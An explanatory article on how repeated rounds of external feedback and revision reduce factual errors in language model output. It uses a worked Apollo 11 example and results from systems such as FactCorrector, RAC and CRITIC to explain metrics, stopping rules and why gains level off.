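# How repeated rounds of feedback and revision reduce factual errors in language model output, and why the gains level off

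## What counts as a factual error, external feedback and a round of revision

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write fluent text that includes some false statements. A revision loop is one way to reduce the number. The model writes a draft, receives feedback on its errors from outside (from a search engine, a source document, another model or a person), and rewrites the draft. This repeats until a stopping rule is met. Researchers have built such loops for biographies, summaries of scientific papers and answers to general-knowledge questions. Errors usually fall most in the first round or two, and further rounds change little. There are several competing explanations for this pattern, and comparing them requires some agreement on what an error is and how to count one.

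Suppose a user asks a model for a short account of the Apollo 11 mission and gets this draft:

> Apollo 11 landed on the Moon on 20 July 1969. Neil Armstrong and Buzz Aldrin walked on the surface for about five hours while Michael Collins stayed in orbit. The crew splashed down in the Atlantic on 24 July, and President Nixon met them aboard the recovery ship.

Two claims in the draft are false. The walk lasted about two and a half hours, and the crew came down in the Pacific. A checker, the system that decides which claims are wrong and writes the feedback, compares the draft with an encyclopedia article and returns two comments, one with the correct length of the walk and the other with the correct ocean. The reviser, the model that rewrites the draft, receives the request, the draft and the comments, and changes "five hours" to "two and a half hours" and "Atlantic" to "Pacific".

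A round is one pass of feedback followed by one rewrite. The first draft is round 0, and the revised text is the result of round 1. In practice, the checker usually has to find the claims and the evidence itself, and it sometimes gets them wrong.

### Two senses of error

Whether a statement is a factual error depends on what we compare it with. When a model summarises a document, an error is a statement that conflicts with the document, but when it answers a question with no document attached, an error is a statement that is false of the world. Researchers call both "hallucinations". *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) describes how the word first meant output without grounds in the input and later came to include fluent text that is wrong.

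The two false Apollo claims are errors in both senses, provided the document is accurate. The claim about President Nixon is true, but if the task had been to summarise a short newspaper piece that didn't mention him, many summarisation studies would mark it wrong because the piece neither supports nor contradicts it. *ISQA* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024), a revision loop for scientific summaries, uses this stricter rule and counts a statement as an error unless the source paper states it, heavily implies it or logically entails it. Conversely, if the newspaper had misprinted "Atlantic" for "Pacific", a summary that repeated the misprint would be faithful to the newspaper but false.

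Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, give a real example of a summary that added a true fact missing from its source. A news article about a candidate for mayor of London did not give the year of the election, and one model's summary correctly supplied "2016". But their annotators found unsupported content in more than 70% of one-sentence summaries of BBC articles, and over 90% of the material from outside the article was wrong. Treating every unsupported addition as false would therefore have done little harm with those models. It is less safe with models that know more, and even in 2020 the pretrained models had the highest share of true additions.

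Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, turn the distinction into two tests for an answer to a question. An answer fails on faithfulness if any of its claims lacks support in the reference answer. It fails on factual correctness only if a claim contradicts the reference or is a specific assertion, such as a date, name or number, that is untrue. Both tests give the same result for a correct answer on its own, a correct answer with a false detail added, and a wrong answer, but a correct answer with a true detail that the reference lacks fails only on faithfulness.

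On 900 answers that people had labelled for factual correctness, most of the models acting as judges agreed better with the human labels when instructed to judge correctness instead of faithfulness. Confusing the two distorts scores, and in a revision loop it would also lead the reviser to remove true statements, because a checker that tests faithfulness against a reference that covers too little will flag them for removal.

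### Counting errors claim by claim

A long text is rarely all right or all wrong, and the same goes for single sentences. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FACTSCORE*, examined biographies by ChatGPT and found that 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported information. Their remedy, which later work on long texts has widely borrowed, is to split the text into claims, short statements that each carry one piece of information, and to look up every claim in a chosen source. They used Wikipedia. The resulting score is factual precision:

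precision = supported claims / all claims

The definition is deliberately tied to a particular source rather than to truth in general. It also assumes that whether the source supports a claim is beyond dispute, that the source does not contradict itself, and that all claims have equal weight, so naming the wrong ocean counts as much as naming the wrong astronaut.

The Apollo draft splits into eight claims: the landing and its date, Armstrong's walk, Aldrin's walk, the length of the walk, Collins in orbit, the date of the splashdown, the ocean where it happened, and the meeting with Nixon. The encyclopedia supports six, so the draft's precision is 6/8, or 0.75. The newspaper piece, which doesn't mention Nixon, supports five, so the same draft's precision against it is 5/8, or 0.625.

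Precision doesn't measure what a text leaves out, as Min and colleagues point out. Two of the models they tested, the 7-billion-parameter versions of Alpaca and Vicuna, both scored around 40%. But Alpaca wrote about 17 claims per biography and Vicuna about 46, so Alpaca made roughly 7 supported claims and Vicuna roughly 18. A model could score higher than both by writing only one sentence that it is likely to get right.

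Recall at K is a partial cure. K is the number of supported claims that a sufficiently full answer should contain, and the score rises until the text reaches that number:

recall at K = min(supported claims / K, 1)

F1 at K is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), or zero when the text has no supported claims. *FACTCORRECTOR* (Carnerero-Cano, Pronesti and colleagues, 2026), another revision loop, sets K to the median number of claims in its data. The scores below are for the Apollo draft and three possible revisions, with K set to 10 and the encyclopedia as evidence.

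| Version | Supported / all claims | Precision | Recall at 10 | F1 at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 0 draft | 6 / 8 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| Both errors corrected | 8 / 8 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| Both false claims deleted | 6 / 6 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Whole splashdown clause deleted, "five hours" left in | 5 / 6 | 0.83 | 0.50 | 0.63 |

Precision is the same whether the reviser corrects the two errors or cuts them, so only recall distinguishes the two revisions. In the last row, the reviser doubted the claim about the ocean and dropped the clause containing it, which also removed the correct date. Precision rises even though the text has lost a true statement and still contains a false one. In general, removing one supported claim along with one unsupported claim raises precision whenever more than half of the text's claims were supported.

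Cutting a single unsupported claim cannot lower recall at K if the checker and evaluator use the same evidence, because recall counts only supported claims. Recall can fall if the checker has less evidence than the evaluator. A checker with only the newspaper piece would flag the Nixon claim. Deleting it would raise precision against the newspaper from 0.625 to 0.71 but lower recall against the encyclopedia from 0.60 to 0.50. Feedback loops encourage this kind of cut. In the worked example that Carnerero-Cano and colleagues give, the feedback marks a claim for removal when the evidence leaves it undecided, and precision rises from 0.42 to 0.93 in one round.

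### Scores built from questions and answers

Work on summaries often uses a different kind of score. Wang, Cho and Lewis (2020), in *Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries*, introduced a measure called QAGS. One model generates questions from the summary. A second model answers each question twice, once from the summary and once from the source document. The measure then compares each pair of answers by the words they share, from 0 for none to 1 for a perfect match, and takes the average over all questions. (This word overlap also goes by the name F1, but it is a different quantity from F1 at K.)

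In one example, a summary of a rugby report credited Kevin Sinfield with a first try of the season, but the report named Joel Moon. The two texts therefore give answers with no words in common to the question "Who scored their first try of the season?" Both texts answer a question about the number of matches with "six matches", so that question gets the full score.

A summary that copies its entire source gets a perfect QAGS score, and one that omits nearly everything can also score well. *QuestEval* (Scialom, Dray and colleagues, 2021) therefore adds questions drawn from the source, weighted by their estimated importance, and checks whether the summary contains the answers. The QuestEval score is the harmonic mean of this recall score and a precision score much like QAGS.

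Matching words is a crude way to compare answers. For example, "ACL" and "Association for Computational Linguistics" score 0 because they share no words. QuestEval avoids this problem for recall by checking only whether the summary contains an answer, so wrong answers also get credit. It still uses word matching for precision.

On one set of human-rated summaries, the precision half of QuestEval alone correlated at 0.465 with people's ratings of factual consistency, against 0.42 for the full score. The full score correlated better with ratings of relevance. A rise in QuestEval from one round to the next may therefore mean fewer errors, better coverage, or both.

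The mismatched answers can also serve as feedback. In *LongSumEval*, Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) have a language model write the questions, including "why" and "how" questions, which the older measures mostly lacked. For each mismatch, they give the reviser the question, the summary's answer and the document's answer. This is efficient because one measure provides both the feedback and the reported score, but the revisions then directly target that score, so a separate measurement becomes more important.

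### External feedback and a model's opinion of its own draft

External feedback is based on something other than the reviser's own opinion. *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) lists its usual sources: search engines and other tools, document collections, reference answers, people and stronger models. The alternative is to ask the model to criticise its own draft without new information. *More Yap Less Meaning* (2026) calls the two kinds extrinsic and intrinsic feedback.

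Whether revision corrects a factual error depends largely on whether the feedback comes from outside the model. A model that wrote "Atlantic" because it has the wrong ocean stored will probably approve the word on rereading. The survey *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states that internal feedback cannot identify the missing information when an error comes from a gap in the model's knowledge. Kamoi and colleagues reviewed the literature up to May 2024 and found no convincing case of a model correcting itself on general tasks through prompting alone, though they did find success where reliable external feedback was available.

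In late 2025, stronger models still gained much more from external feedback than from reviewing their own answers. *RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) graded answers to 1,000 problems against checklists and let each model revise over five turns. Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 1.8 percentage points when it had to find its own faults. Claude Opus 4.1 gained almost 80 points, reaching 98.4%, when each new turn listed the checklist items that its previous answer had failed. The comparison favours external feedback because the comments came from the same checklist that produced the grade. The checklists also cover mathematics, law and essay writing, so the scores don't measure factual accuracy alone. Still, the models could make corrections that they could not identify on their own.

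Some systems are borderline cases of external feedback. *CRITIC* (Gou, Shao and colleagues, 2023) describes a loop in which a single model writes the answer, composes a Google query to check it, reads the results and writes the critique. The model makes almost every judgement itself, but the text of the web page comes from outside, and the experiments isolate its effect. On a set of ambiguous questions, ChatGPT's first answers scored 64.3 for word overlap with the reference answers. The full loop raised this to 74.9. When the model had to make up the evidence instead of searching for it, the score reached only 67.3. An older model, text-davinci-003, rose from 58.6 to 64.9 with search and fell slightly to 58.3 without it.

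The feedback in this loop counts as external because the page can contain a fact that the model lacks. But the feedback still depends partly on the model's own output, since the model chooses the query and interprets the result. If it doesn't flag a claim as uncertain, it may never run a search to check it.

### The plateau

A plateau is the stretch of rounds over which measured factuality no longer rises. If the Apollo checker had missed the Atlantic error, precision would have gone from 0.75 to 0.875 in round 1 and stayed there, with one false claim still in the text. A limit on the number of rounds can end the process before it reaches a plateau. Gou and colleagues, for example, allowed at most three corrections, so factuality may still have been rising when the rounds ran out.

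Li and colleagues tested a feedback loop for scientific summaries with three open models on two collections of papers. The QAGS and QuestEval scores levelled off around the fourth or fifth step. With feedback, the QAGS scores were between about 49% and 62%.

On one of the collections, the summaries by Llama 2 scored 61% on QAGS, but this does not mean that about 40% of their statements were false. Differences in wording and QAGS's own question-answering mistakes also lower the score. When human annotators read a sample from 20 papers, they judged 90% of the sentences factual, up from 79% without the feedback. The level at which scores plateau therefore depends heavily on the measure.

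## How a revision loop finds and fixes a false claim

The checker in the Apollo example already had the right encyclopedia article and made no mistakes, but a working loop has to find its own evidence, starting from a plain paragraph of text. FactCorrector, which Carnerero-Cano and colleagues at IBM published in January 2026, does this in separate stages. The stages that judge the claims come from an earlier fact-checker, FactReasoner, and the reviser can be any language model that follows instructions.

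### One round of FactCorrector

The system first scores the draft's factual precision. If the score is below a chosen threshold, a round begins:

1. A language model splits the draft into claims.
2. The model rewrites each claim so that it makes sense on its own, replacing pronouns and partial names with full ones.
3. The model writes a Google query for each claim, and the system collects the top three results, with up to 4,000 characters of text from each page.
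4. The model decides whether each passage supports a claim, contradicts it or has no bearing on it. It also compares the passages with one another.
5. The system calculates the probability that each claim is true. It labels the claim true if the probability is above 0.5, false if it is below 0.5 and unverified if it is exactly 0.5.
6. The reviser receives the false and unverified claims, along with the passages that bear on the false ones, and rewrites the answer.
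7. The system scores the rewrite. If precision has risen, the rewrite replaces the draft, and another round begins unless the score has reached the threshold. If precision has not risen, the system discards the rewrite and stops.

Step 2 prevents misleading searches. "The crew splashed down in the Atlantic" is false of Apollo 11 but true of Apollo 9, so a search for that sentence could easily return a page that supports it.

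Step 5 uses a graphical model, a network in which every claim and every passage is a variable that can be true or false. Each claim starts with a probability of 0.5, and a passage from a reliable source starts with 0.99. A link between two variables carries the probability that one supports or contradicts the other. The system gives a weight to every combination of true and false values and then calculates:

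P(claim is true) = weight of the combinations in which the claim is true / weight of all combinations

Suppose one reliable passage contradicts the claim about the Atlantic, and the model assigns that contradiction a probability of 0.9. A simple way to encode the link is to give a weight of 0.1 to the case where the passage and the claim are both true, and 0.9 to every other case. If the claim starts with a probability of 0.5 and the passage with 0.99, the cases where the claim is true have a total weight of 0.5 × (0.99 × 0.1 + 0.01 × 0.9) = 0.054, and the cases where it is false have a total weight of 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. The probability that the claim is true is therefore 0.054 / 0.504, or about 0.11. If the model also assigns a probability of 0.6 that a second reliable passage supports the claim, the result rises to about 0.15, and the claim still counts as false.

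A claim with no linked passages stays at 0.5, so "unverified" usually means that the search found nothing relevant, not that it found evidence against the claim.

This checking takes a lot of computation. An answer with eight claims and three search results for each could have 24 passages, and comparing every claim with every passage would take 192 comparisons each time the system scores a text.

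In the paper's worked example, one round of revision raises precision from 0.42 to 0.93. The draft has five claims, and the search finds eight passages with 19 links. The system labels two claims true, two false and one unverified, so a simple count would put the starting precision at 0.40. The reviser receives the two false claims with seven of the passages. The new text omits the unverified claim but still contains one false claim. At a precision of 0.93, one false claim implies about 14 claims in total, so the rewrite was probably almost three times as long as the draft.

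### Gains on three sets of answers

Carnerero-Cano and colleagues tested the system with four models. In each test, a single model checked the answers, rewrote them and scored the results. All four models started with the same drafts, so the starting scores differ because the models judged those drafts differently.

The first set, VELI5, has 200 answers to questions from a Reddit forum for simple explanations. It draws on a collection in which half the answers are popular replies by people and half are falsehoods that a language model wrote on request. The second set has 183 biographies by ChatGPT, and the third has 200 answers by Llama 3.3 to questions from the AskHistorians forum. The table shows mean precision before and after correction, with the precision when the model rewrote the answer without retrieved evidence in brackets.

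| Model | VELI5 | Biographies | AskHistorians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.78 → 0.97 (0.95) | 0.65 → 0.91 (0.76) | 0.89 → 0.92 (0.89) |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 0.70 → 0.93 (0.91) | 0.64 → 0.87 (0.72) | 0.84 → 0.87 (0.82) |
| Granite 4.0 Small | 0.74 → 0.93 (0.94) | 0.72 → 0.90 (0.71) | 0.89 → 0.90 (0.84) |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.62 → 0.84 (0.72) | 0.56 → 0.75 (0.33) | 0.69 → 0.67 (0.42) |

The gains on VELI5 are large, but for three of the models, rewriting from memory did about as well. Many of the drafts were deliberately wrong, so a model could improve on them just by answering the question itself. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues also suspect that the models had seen similar Reddit content in training. Evidence made much more difference on the biographies, where gpt-oss fell to 0.33 without it and reached 0.75 with it. (The paper's appendix puts the final gpt-oss score on VELI5 at 0.82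 instead of 0.84.)

The graphical model's contribution to the gains is less clear. A simpler method ran one search for the question, then gave the reviser the pages it found and a list of doubtful claims. On the biographies, it scored 0.93 with Llama and 0.79 with gpt-oss, slightly better than FactCorrector, but it did much worse than FactCorrector with Granite.

Higher precision also came partly from longer answers. With gpt-oss, the average VELI5 answer grew from 8 claims to 15. Based on these averages and the precision scores, an answer had roughly 3.0 unsupported claims before correction and 2.4 after it, so most of the rise in precision from 0.62 to 0.84 came from adding supported claims. Llama's answers also grew, from 11 claims to 19, but their unsupported claims fell from about 2.4 to 0.6, so the system removed most of the errors.

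On AskHistorians, the gains were close to zero. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues attribute this to the high precision of the drafts, which left little to correct. That explanation fits the three models that started with precision between 0.84 and 0.89, but not gpt-oss, which started at 0.69 and finished at 0.67.

The fall is also odd because FactCorrector is supposed to keep a rewrite only if it scores higher. Either the same text got a different score the second time, or these runs skipped the comparison. The paper does not report the threshold or how many rounds the system ran, so readers cannot tell from its results how much of each gain came from the first round.

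A fourth test measured how often the system leaves correct statements alone. The system received 100 true claims, each with one supporting passage and one passage of misinformation. A separate model judged that the corrected version kept the original meaning for 87% of claims with Mixtral, 78% with Granite, 66% with gpt-oss and 60% with Llama. Llama altered the most true claims in this test, although it had the highest precision on VELI5.

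### Correcting claims one at a time

*RAC* (Li and Flanigan, 2024) describes an older method that uses less computation than FactCorrector. It searches once per answer and makes one pass of corrections. For a biography, the search query is the person's name and the word "Wikipedia". A language model splits the draft into claims and corrects each one separately against the same retrieved text. It then rewrites the draft using the full list of claims, including those that were already correct. FactCorrector instead searches for each claim, considers the evidence together and can run further rounds.

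One pass produced large gains with the weaker models of the time. Precision on biographies rose from 48.7% to 79.8% with Llama 2 7B and from 78.9% to 88.2% with GPT-3.5. RAC also did better than FactCorrector with gpt-oss on the AskHistorians answers in the IBM tests, raising precision from 0.69 to 0.77. Those drafts evidently contained errors that a model could correct, at least by that checker's standards.

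Correcting each claim separately can produce strange prose. In one example, Llama 2 invented an older brother and a debut album for the actress Sara Paxton. The corrected biography states that she does not have a brother of that name and did not release that album. Both statements may be accurate, but they don't belong in a biography. A claim-by-claim score can still count them as correct.

Li and Flanigan also tested checking the claims first and correcting only the false ones. Whether this helped depended on the quality of the draft. When Llama 2 used retrieved documents to write its draft, the draft's precision was 90.2%. Correcting every claim reduced this to 81.4%, because the model introduced errors into claims that had been right. Checking first and correcting only the false claims gave 90.7%.

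The opposite happened with drafts written from memory. Llama 2 reached 79.8% when it corrected everything but only 50.4% when it checked first, because its check removed many needed corrections. If the same holds within a loop, correcting everything may work best in the first round but do harm in later rounds, when most claims are already right.

### What a feedback message can contain

Checkers differ in how much information they pass on to the reviser. The table lists six kinds, with the false claim about the Atlantic as the example.

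| Content | Example | What the reviser must still do |
|---|---|---|
| Bare verdict | "The answer contains an error." | Find the error and the correct fact |
| Location | "The ocean is wrong." | Find the correct fact |
| Reason | "The recovery ship was in a different ocean." | Work out which ocean it was |
| Contradicting evidence | A passage about the recovery ship in the Pacific | Read the passage, judge it and extract the fact |
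| Corrected fact | "The crew came down in the Pacific." | Fit the fact into the text |
| Confirmation | "The date, 24 July, is correct." | Keep the date in the rewrite |

Feedback that only labels a claim false is of little use to a reviser that has the wrong ocean stored. The model may identify the false sentence, but it has no better answer to put there. Evidence can supply the answer if the reviser can interpret the passage. When the feedback states the correct fact, the reviser only has to edit the text, though it may also need to change other sentences that depended on the old version. Confirming that a claim is true protects it from needless changes, and this kind of feedback can accompany any of the other five.

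FactCorrector's feedback quotes each false claim, attaches the relevant passages and labels each passage as supporting or contradicting the claim. The reviser must work out the correct fact from them, and the prompt forbids it to use its own knowledge. If the passages disagree, the rewrite is supposed to reflect the disagreement. In one example in the prompt, the draft says George has three siblings, and a passage also says three but then lists four names. The sample answer says that George has either three or four siblings.

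The prompt doesn't list the claims that the checker found to be true, and it includes an instruction not to copy the original answer. The reviser therefore has to select what to keep, and human readers found that some correct claims were missing from the rewrites.

In Nguyen and colleagues' work on summaries, the feedback already includes the corrected fact, so the reviser doesn't have to search a source document that may be tens of thousands of words long. RAC gives the reviser a list of corrected and confirmed claims, all presented as verified facts.

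Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, measured how much three of these levels help. They took answers that OpenAI's o3 model gave to difficult questions and had another model plant an error in each, for example by swapping a name or reversing a condition. A reviser then had one attempt to repair each answer. A judging model, which agreed well with human annotators on this task, decided whether the repair had worked. The table shows the share of errors that each of two revisers fixed.

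| Feedback | Gemini 3 Flash | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3% | 49.2% |
| An error exists | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| What the error is | 92.8% | 65.9% |
| How to fix it | 95.6% | 80.8% |

More detailed feedback helped both models, but the smaller one gained far more. Qwen's largest improvement, about 15 percentage points, came when the feedback went from describing the error to explaining how to fix it. Even with that explanation, Qwen failed to correct almost a fifth of the answers.

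These figures probably overstate how much a bare verdict helps a model fix factual errors. Most of the questions were about code, mathematics or logic, where a model can often detect a planted mistake by working through the rest of the answer. The experiment also didn't test reasons, retrieved evidence or confirmation, so it doesn't show whether FactCorrector would do better if its checker supplied the corrected fact.

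### When to stop

Every revision loop needs a stopping rule. FactCorrector and the loop by Nguyen and colleagues both stop when the score reaches a threshold, which assumes that the score is accurate and that any remaining errors are not worth another round. Some texts might never reach the threshold, so both systems have a second rule to keep the loop from running forever.

FactCorrector's second rule is to stop after the first rewrite that fails to raise precision. The assumption is that further rewrites would probably fail too, which is plausible because the system returns to the previous draft, and another round would begin with the same text and much the same feedback. But a language model can produce different rewrites from the same prompt, so the next attempt might have worked.

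Another approach is to stop when the checker finds no more errors, as Gou and colleagues do in CRITIC. This assumes that the checker hasn't missed any.

CRITIC also stops if the answer stays the same for two consecutive corrections. Long texts rarely stay identical from round to round, so *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?* (2026) proposes stopping once the changes remain below a small threshold for several rounds. It bases this on experiments in which models revised their own text and the changes quickly shrank towards a low, steady level. Rules of this kind treat a stable text as finished, but the text will also be stable if the reviser ignores the feedback.

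A fixed cap on the number of rounds limits computation and requires no judgement about the text, but it allows as many attempts for an easy answer as for a hard one.

Shrivastava (2026), in *Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops*, compared several of these rules on identical drafts. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model answered 60 questions and revised each answer up to a cap of six rounds, counting the first draft as one. Another copy of the model acted as critic, and both had the relevant passages. Shrivastava then worked out where each rule would have stopped:

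- Waiting for the critic's approval saved nothing, because every run went to the full six rounds.
- Stopping when the meaning of the answer had barely changed for two rounds ended the process after 3.9 rounds on average. It used 38% fewer tokens (the units of text that models process) than the six-round cap, with almost no difference in quality.
- A combined rule that also stopped when the quality score failed to rise ended after 2.4 rounds. It used more than twice as many tokens as the cap, since scoring every draft was so expensive.

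Returning the first draft took the least computation and had the highest average score of the practical options, 0.700 against 0.670 after six rounds. The questions had short answers that the model could often get right at once, so this is weak evidence about long texts. Choosing the best-scoring draft for each question in hindsight would have reached 0.785, and none of the rules came close. Some of that gap probably comes from noise in the scores, which the same small model produced. The highest of six noisy scores will usually beat the average even if all six drafts are equally good.

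### Which draft to keep

Stopping at the right time doesn't guarantee that the last draft is the best one. Nguyen and colleagues' procedure replaces each draft with its rewrite and returns the last version. It also adds missing information before it corrects factual errors. On summaries of scientific papers, the average coverage score rose from 0.532 to 0.586, but factual consistency fell from 0.778 to 0.732. A rule that rejected any rewrite with lower consistency would have blocked some of those rewrites, along with the information they added.

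FactCorrector's acceptance rule prevents its measured precision from falling between rounds, and the loop ends the first time that score does not rise. A plateau in such a system may therefore reflect a single failed rewrite. The rule can also accept a rewrite that is no better than the draft if the checker overrates it.

The rule accepts or rejects the whole text. Suppose the reviser corrects the ocean in the Apollo draft but introduces a new error by saying that Collins landed on the Moon. Precision stays at 6/8, so FactCorrector discards the rewrite and stops, and the user receives a text that still says the crew splashed down in the Atlantic. A system that accepted changes claim by claim could have kept the correction to the ocean and rejected the new error about Collins.

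## How much each round improves factual accuracy

Many studies of revision loops report scores only for the first draft and the final text. Researchers also have to score the drafts in between to see which rounds improve accuracy. Gou and colleagues did this in 2023 with CRITIC, the loop that checks answers with Google. They used 500 questions each from AmbigNQ, whose questions often have more than one reading; TriviaQA, a trivia set; and HotpotQA, whose answers require combining several facts. Each search gave the model at most 400 characters from the top page.

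Scores generally rose with each round, but by less each time. Gou and colleagues concluded that two or three rounds usually give most of the benefit, but the support for this is weak on these questions because the loop never ran for more than three rounds. The table shows ChatGPT's final scores for word overlap with the reference answers.

| Questions | First draft | Revised without search | Revised with search | Only wrong answers revised |
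|---|---|---|---|---|
| AmbigNQ | 64.3 | 67.3 | 74.9 | 79.9 |
| TriviaQA | 79.2 | 79.9 | 81.7 | 86.6 |
| HotpotQA | 42.8 | 46.1 | 52.9 | 56.9 |

The last column shows results for a variant that also uses search but revises an answer only if it is wrong according to the reference. A real system couldn't do this because it wouldn't have the correct answers. The variant is a useful comparison because it cannot change a right answer to a wrong one. It raised the gain on AmbigNQ from 10.6 points to 15.6. On TriviaQA, where more first drafts were right and could be made wrong by revision, it raised the gain from 2.5 points to 7.4.

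Some of that extra gain may come from having several attempts at the same question. Gou and colleagues also had ChatGPT write new answers from scratch and kept whichever scored best against the reference. This method scored 72.6 on AmbigNQ, well below the 79.9 from revising wrong answers, so the feedback helped there. On TriviaQA it scored 87.1, slightly higher than revision.

### Gains after the first round

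More recent feedback loops also improve accuracy most in the first round. In *KG-Guard*, Sawczyn, Bielak and Kajdanowicz (2026) tested up to five rounds on questions whose answers are entries in a knowledge graph, a database that records how people, places and other things are related. For each question, the system retrieves a small part of the graph, and Llama 4 Scout picks the entries that answer the question. A small neural network, trained on right and wrong answers from the same kind of system, then flags any of those entries that look wrong.

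The feedback lists only the names of the flagged entries, so the model has to find a better answer in the same part of the graph. The loop ends for a question once none of its answers is flagged.

The scores rose by similar amounts on all three question sets. F1 here measures the overlap between the entries the model returned and the correct ones, and an exact match requires the two lists to be identical.

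| Questions | F1 before | F1 after | Exact match before | Exact match after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebQSP | 59.5 | 72.5 | 42.8 | 60.4 |
| ComplexWebQuestions | 57.2 | 71.7 | 51.1 | 68.8 |
| PUGG (Polish) | 53.1 | 67.2 | 45.3 | 62.3 |

The mean gain in F1 was 13.8 points. Most of it came in the first round, and gains then leveled off. Most of the questions that left the loop after being revised needed only one revision, but a substantial share of questions still had flagged answers after round five.

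A question can get stuck like this in at least two ways. The correct answer may be missing from the retrieved part of the graph, in which case revision will not find it. The checker may also keep flagging a correct answer.

*SEPAL* (2026) gives more exact figures for a system in which a critic comments on answers from a team of models over four rounds. Mean accuracy rose from 72.59% to 75.91% in the first round and reached about 76.3% by the fourth, so the first round produced 89% of the total gain.

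These averages combine corrections with new errors. After one round, 6.50% of all answers had gone from wrong to right and 3.19% from right to wrong. After four rounds, the figures were 7.79% and 4.07%, again compared with the first draft. The last three rounds added 1.29 percentage points of corrections and 0.89 points of new errors, a net gain of only 0.40 points.

The results also differed between tasks. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, the gain over the first draft grew from 5.68 points after one round to 6.91 after four. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, the gain shrank from 4.02 points to 3.33. The average can therefore look flat while results improve on one task and worsen on another.

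All of these tests used short answers, which are easy to mark right or wrong. Fewer results track accuracy from round to round on long texts. In Li and colleagues' loop for scientific summaries, described earlier, gains didn't level off until the fourth or fifth step, so improvement doesn't always stop after one or two rounds.

The *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2026) describes a test of one to three editing rounds on long research reports. The editor could read excerpts from sources the system had already found, but could not search for more. In the examples, editing corrected a factual error in one report, but attribution of claims to sources got worse in another. These examples are too few to establish a trend, but they show that editing with access to sources can make a report worse as well as better.

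### Feedback from the same model

When a model revises its own work without outside help, its accuracy often doesn't improve even in the early rounds. Long, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *FINLFQA* with questions about the financial reports of two companies. Finance specialists wrote the reference answers, which are usually about 50 words long and often include a calculation. GPT-4o graded each model's answers on a scale from 3 to 15 for accuracy, correct numbers and support from the reports. Its overall grades correlated closely with those of human experts on a sample of 50 answers (0.85).

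The table compares unrevised answers with two kinds of revision. The 8-billion-parameter model received its external feedback from Fino1, a model of the same size with extra training on finance. The 3-billion-parameter model received it from the much larger Llama 3.3 70B.

| Reviser | Unrevised | Own feedback | Another model's feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.8 | 9.2 | 10.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 8.0 |

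Both models got worse with their own feedback and better with another model's. The 8B model's grade improved slightly, but it improved more on a separate comparison of the numbers in its answers with those in the reference answers. That score rose from 27.0 to 30.9 with feedback from Fino1 and fell to 25.6 with the model's own.

Llama 3.2 1B, the smallest model, gained nothing from the 70B model's comments. Long and colleagues conclude that a reviser needs a certain level of ability to use external feedback. Larger models changed little when they relied on their own feedback. For example, GPT-4o went from 13.7 to 13.5 and Llama 3.3 70B from 12.0 to 12.1.

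In the self-feedback runs, the models had to write short Python programs for their calculations. The loop ran these programs and returned the results or error messages, which were the only external feedback the models received. This feedback helped with the programs but not with the overall grades. The share of programs that ran successfully rose from 26.3% to 29.8% for GPT-4o and from 20.1% to 27.3% for Llama 3.3 70B.

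These are before-and-after scores, and the paper doesn't report how many rounds each answer went through. *GIER* (2025) reports results for each of five rounds of self-feedback. One of its tasks was to judge scientific claims and explain each verdict with evidence. The share of relevant evidence covered by the explanations changed by +8.3%, +5.4%, +1.7%, +0.1% and −0.9% in successive rounds, but the accuracy of the verdicts didn't change at all.

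On a second task, finding the sentences in a privacy policy that answer a question, the model found more of the relevant sentences in each of five rounds, so recall rose. It also included more irrelevant ones, so precision fell steadily.

*Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) reports an even earlier plateau. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 each revised their own answers up to five times, but the gains stopped after the first pass. The paper recommends using the computation to generate new answers or for external verification instead.

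### When scores fall

Extra rounds can also lower factual accuracy when the system has access to outside evidence. *A corrective agentic hybrid RAG and an operations-grounded evaluation* (Sainju, Jarosz and colleagues, 2026) studies a system that answers staff questions at the Advanced Photon Source, an X-ray research facility in Illinois. The system searches logbooks, technical documents and maintenance records, and GPT-5.4 drafts an answer. If the draft scores too low on relevance, support and completeness, the system searches again with a different query and writes a new draft.

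One study varied the maximum number of extra rounds from zero to five and used Claude models to check whether the retrieved records supported each claim in the answers. The average share of supported claims was about 0.89 with no extra rounds, 0.91 with one, and between 0.81 and 0.84 with four or five. Almost every answer changed once the system could run one extra round, so it kept rewriting answers after the revisions had stopped helping.

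The decline is weak evidence that the loop would do harm in normal use. The test had only 19 questions, chosen to favour hard ones, and the gain in the first round was within the margin of error. Sainju and colleagues also set the passing score at 0.9 instead of the usual 0.4 so that nearly every question would trigger the loop. Many good drafts must therefore have been revised, even though revision could improve them only a little and might make them worse.

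Another possible cause is that later drafts drew on poorer records, because the system can switch from a combination of search methods to a single one when a search stalls.

In normal use, the system revises only drafts that fail the lower threshold, for at most two extra rounds. With these settings, adding the loop to the version without a knowledge graph reduced the share of unsupported claims from 9.4% to 7.9% on the full set of 50 questions. Even this difference was too small to be statistically reliable.

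In an older and longer experiment, *What's Wrong?* (Kirstein, Ruas and Gipp, 2024) used GPT-4 Turbo to correct meeting summaries. Separate copies of the model looked for nine types of error, including omissions, repetition and hallucination, and another copy rewrote the summary. After one round, the summaries were about as good as those written by people. The researchers then continued for ten rounds on a quarter of their 169 faulty summaries.

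Some later rounds improved the summaries further, mainly by restoring omitted information. But the gains soon levelled off, and quality sometimes dropped sharply, as in round six. The model that ranked the summaries linked these drops to more repetition and hallucination.

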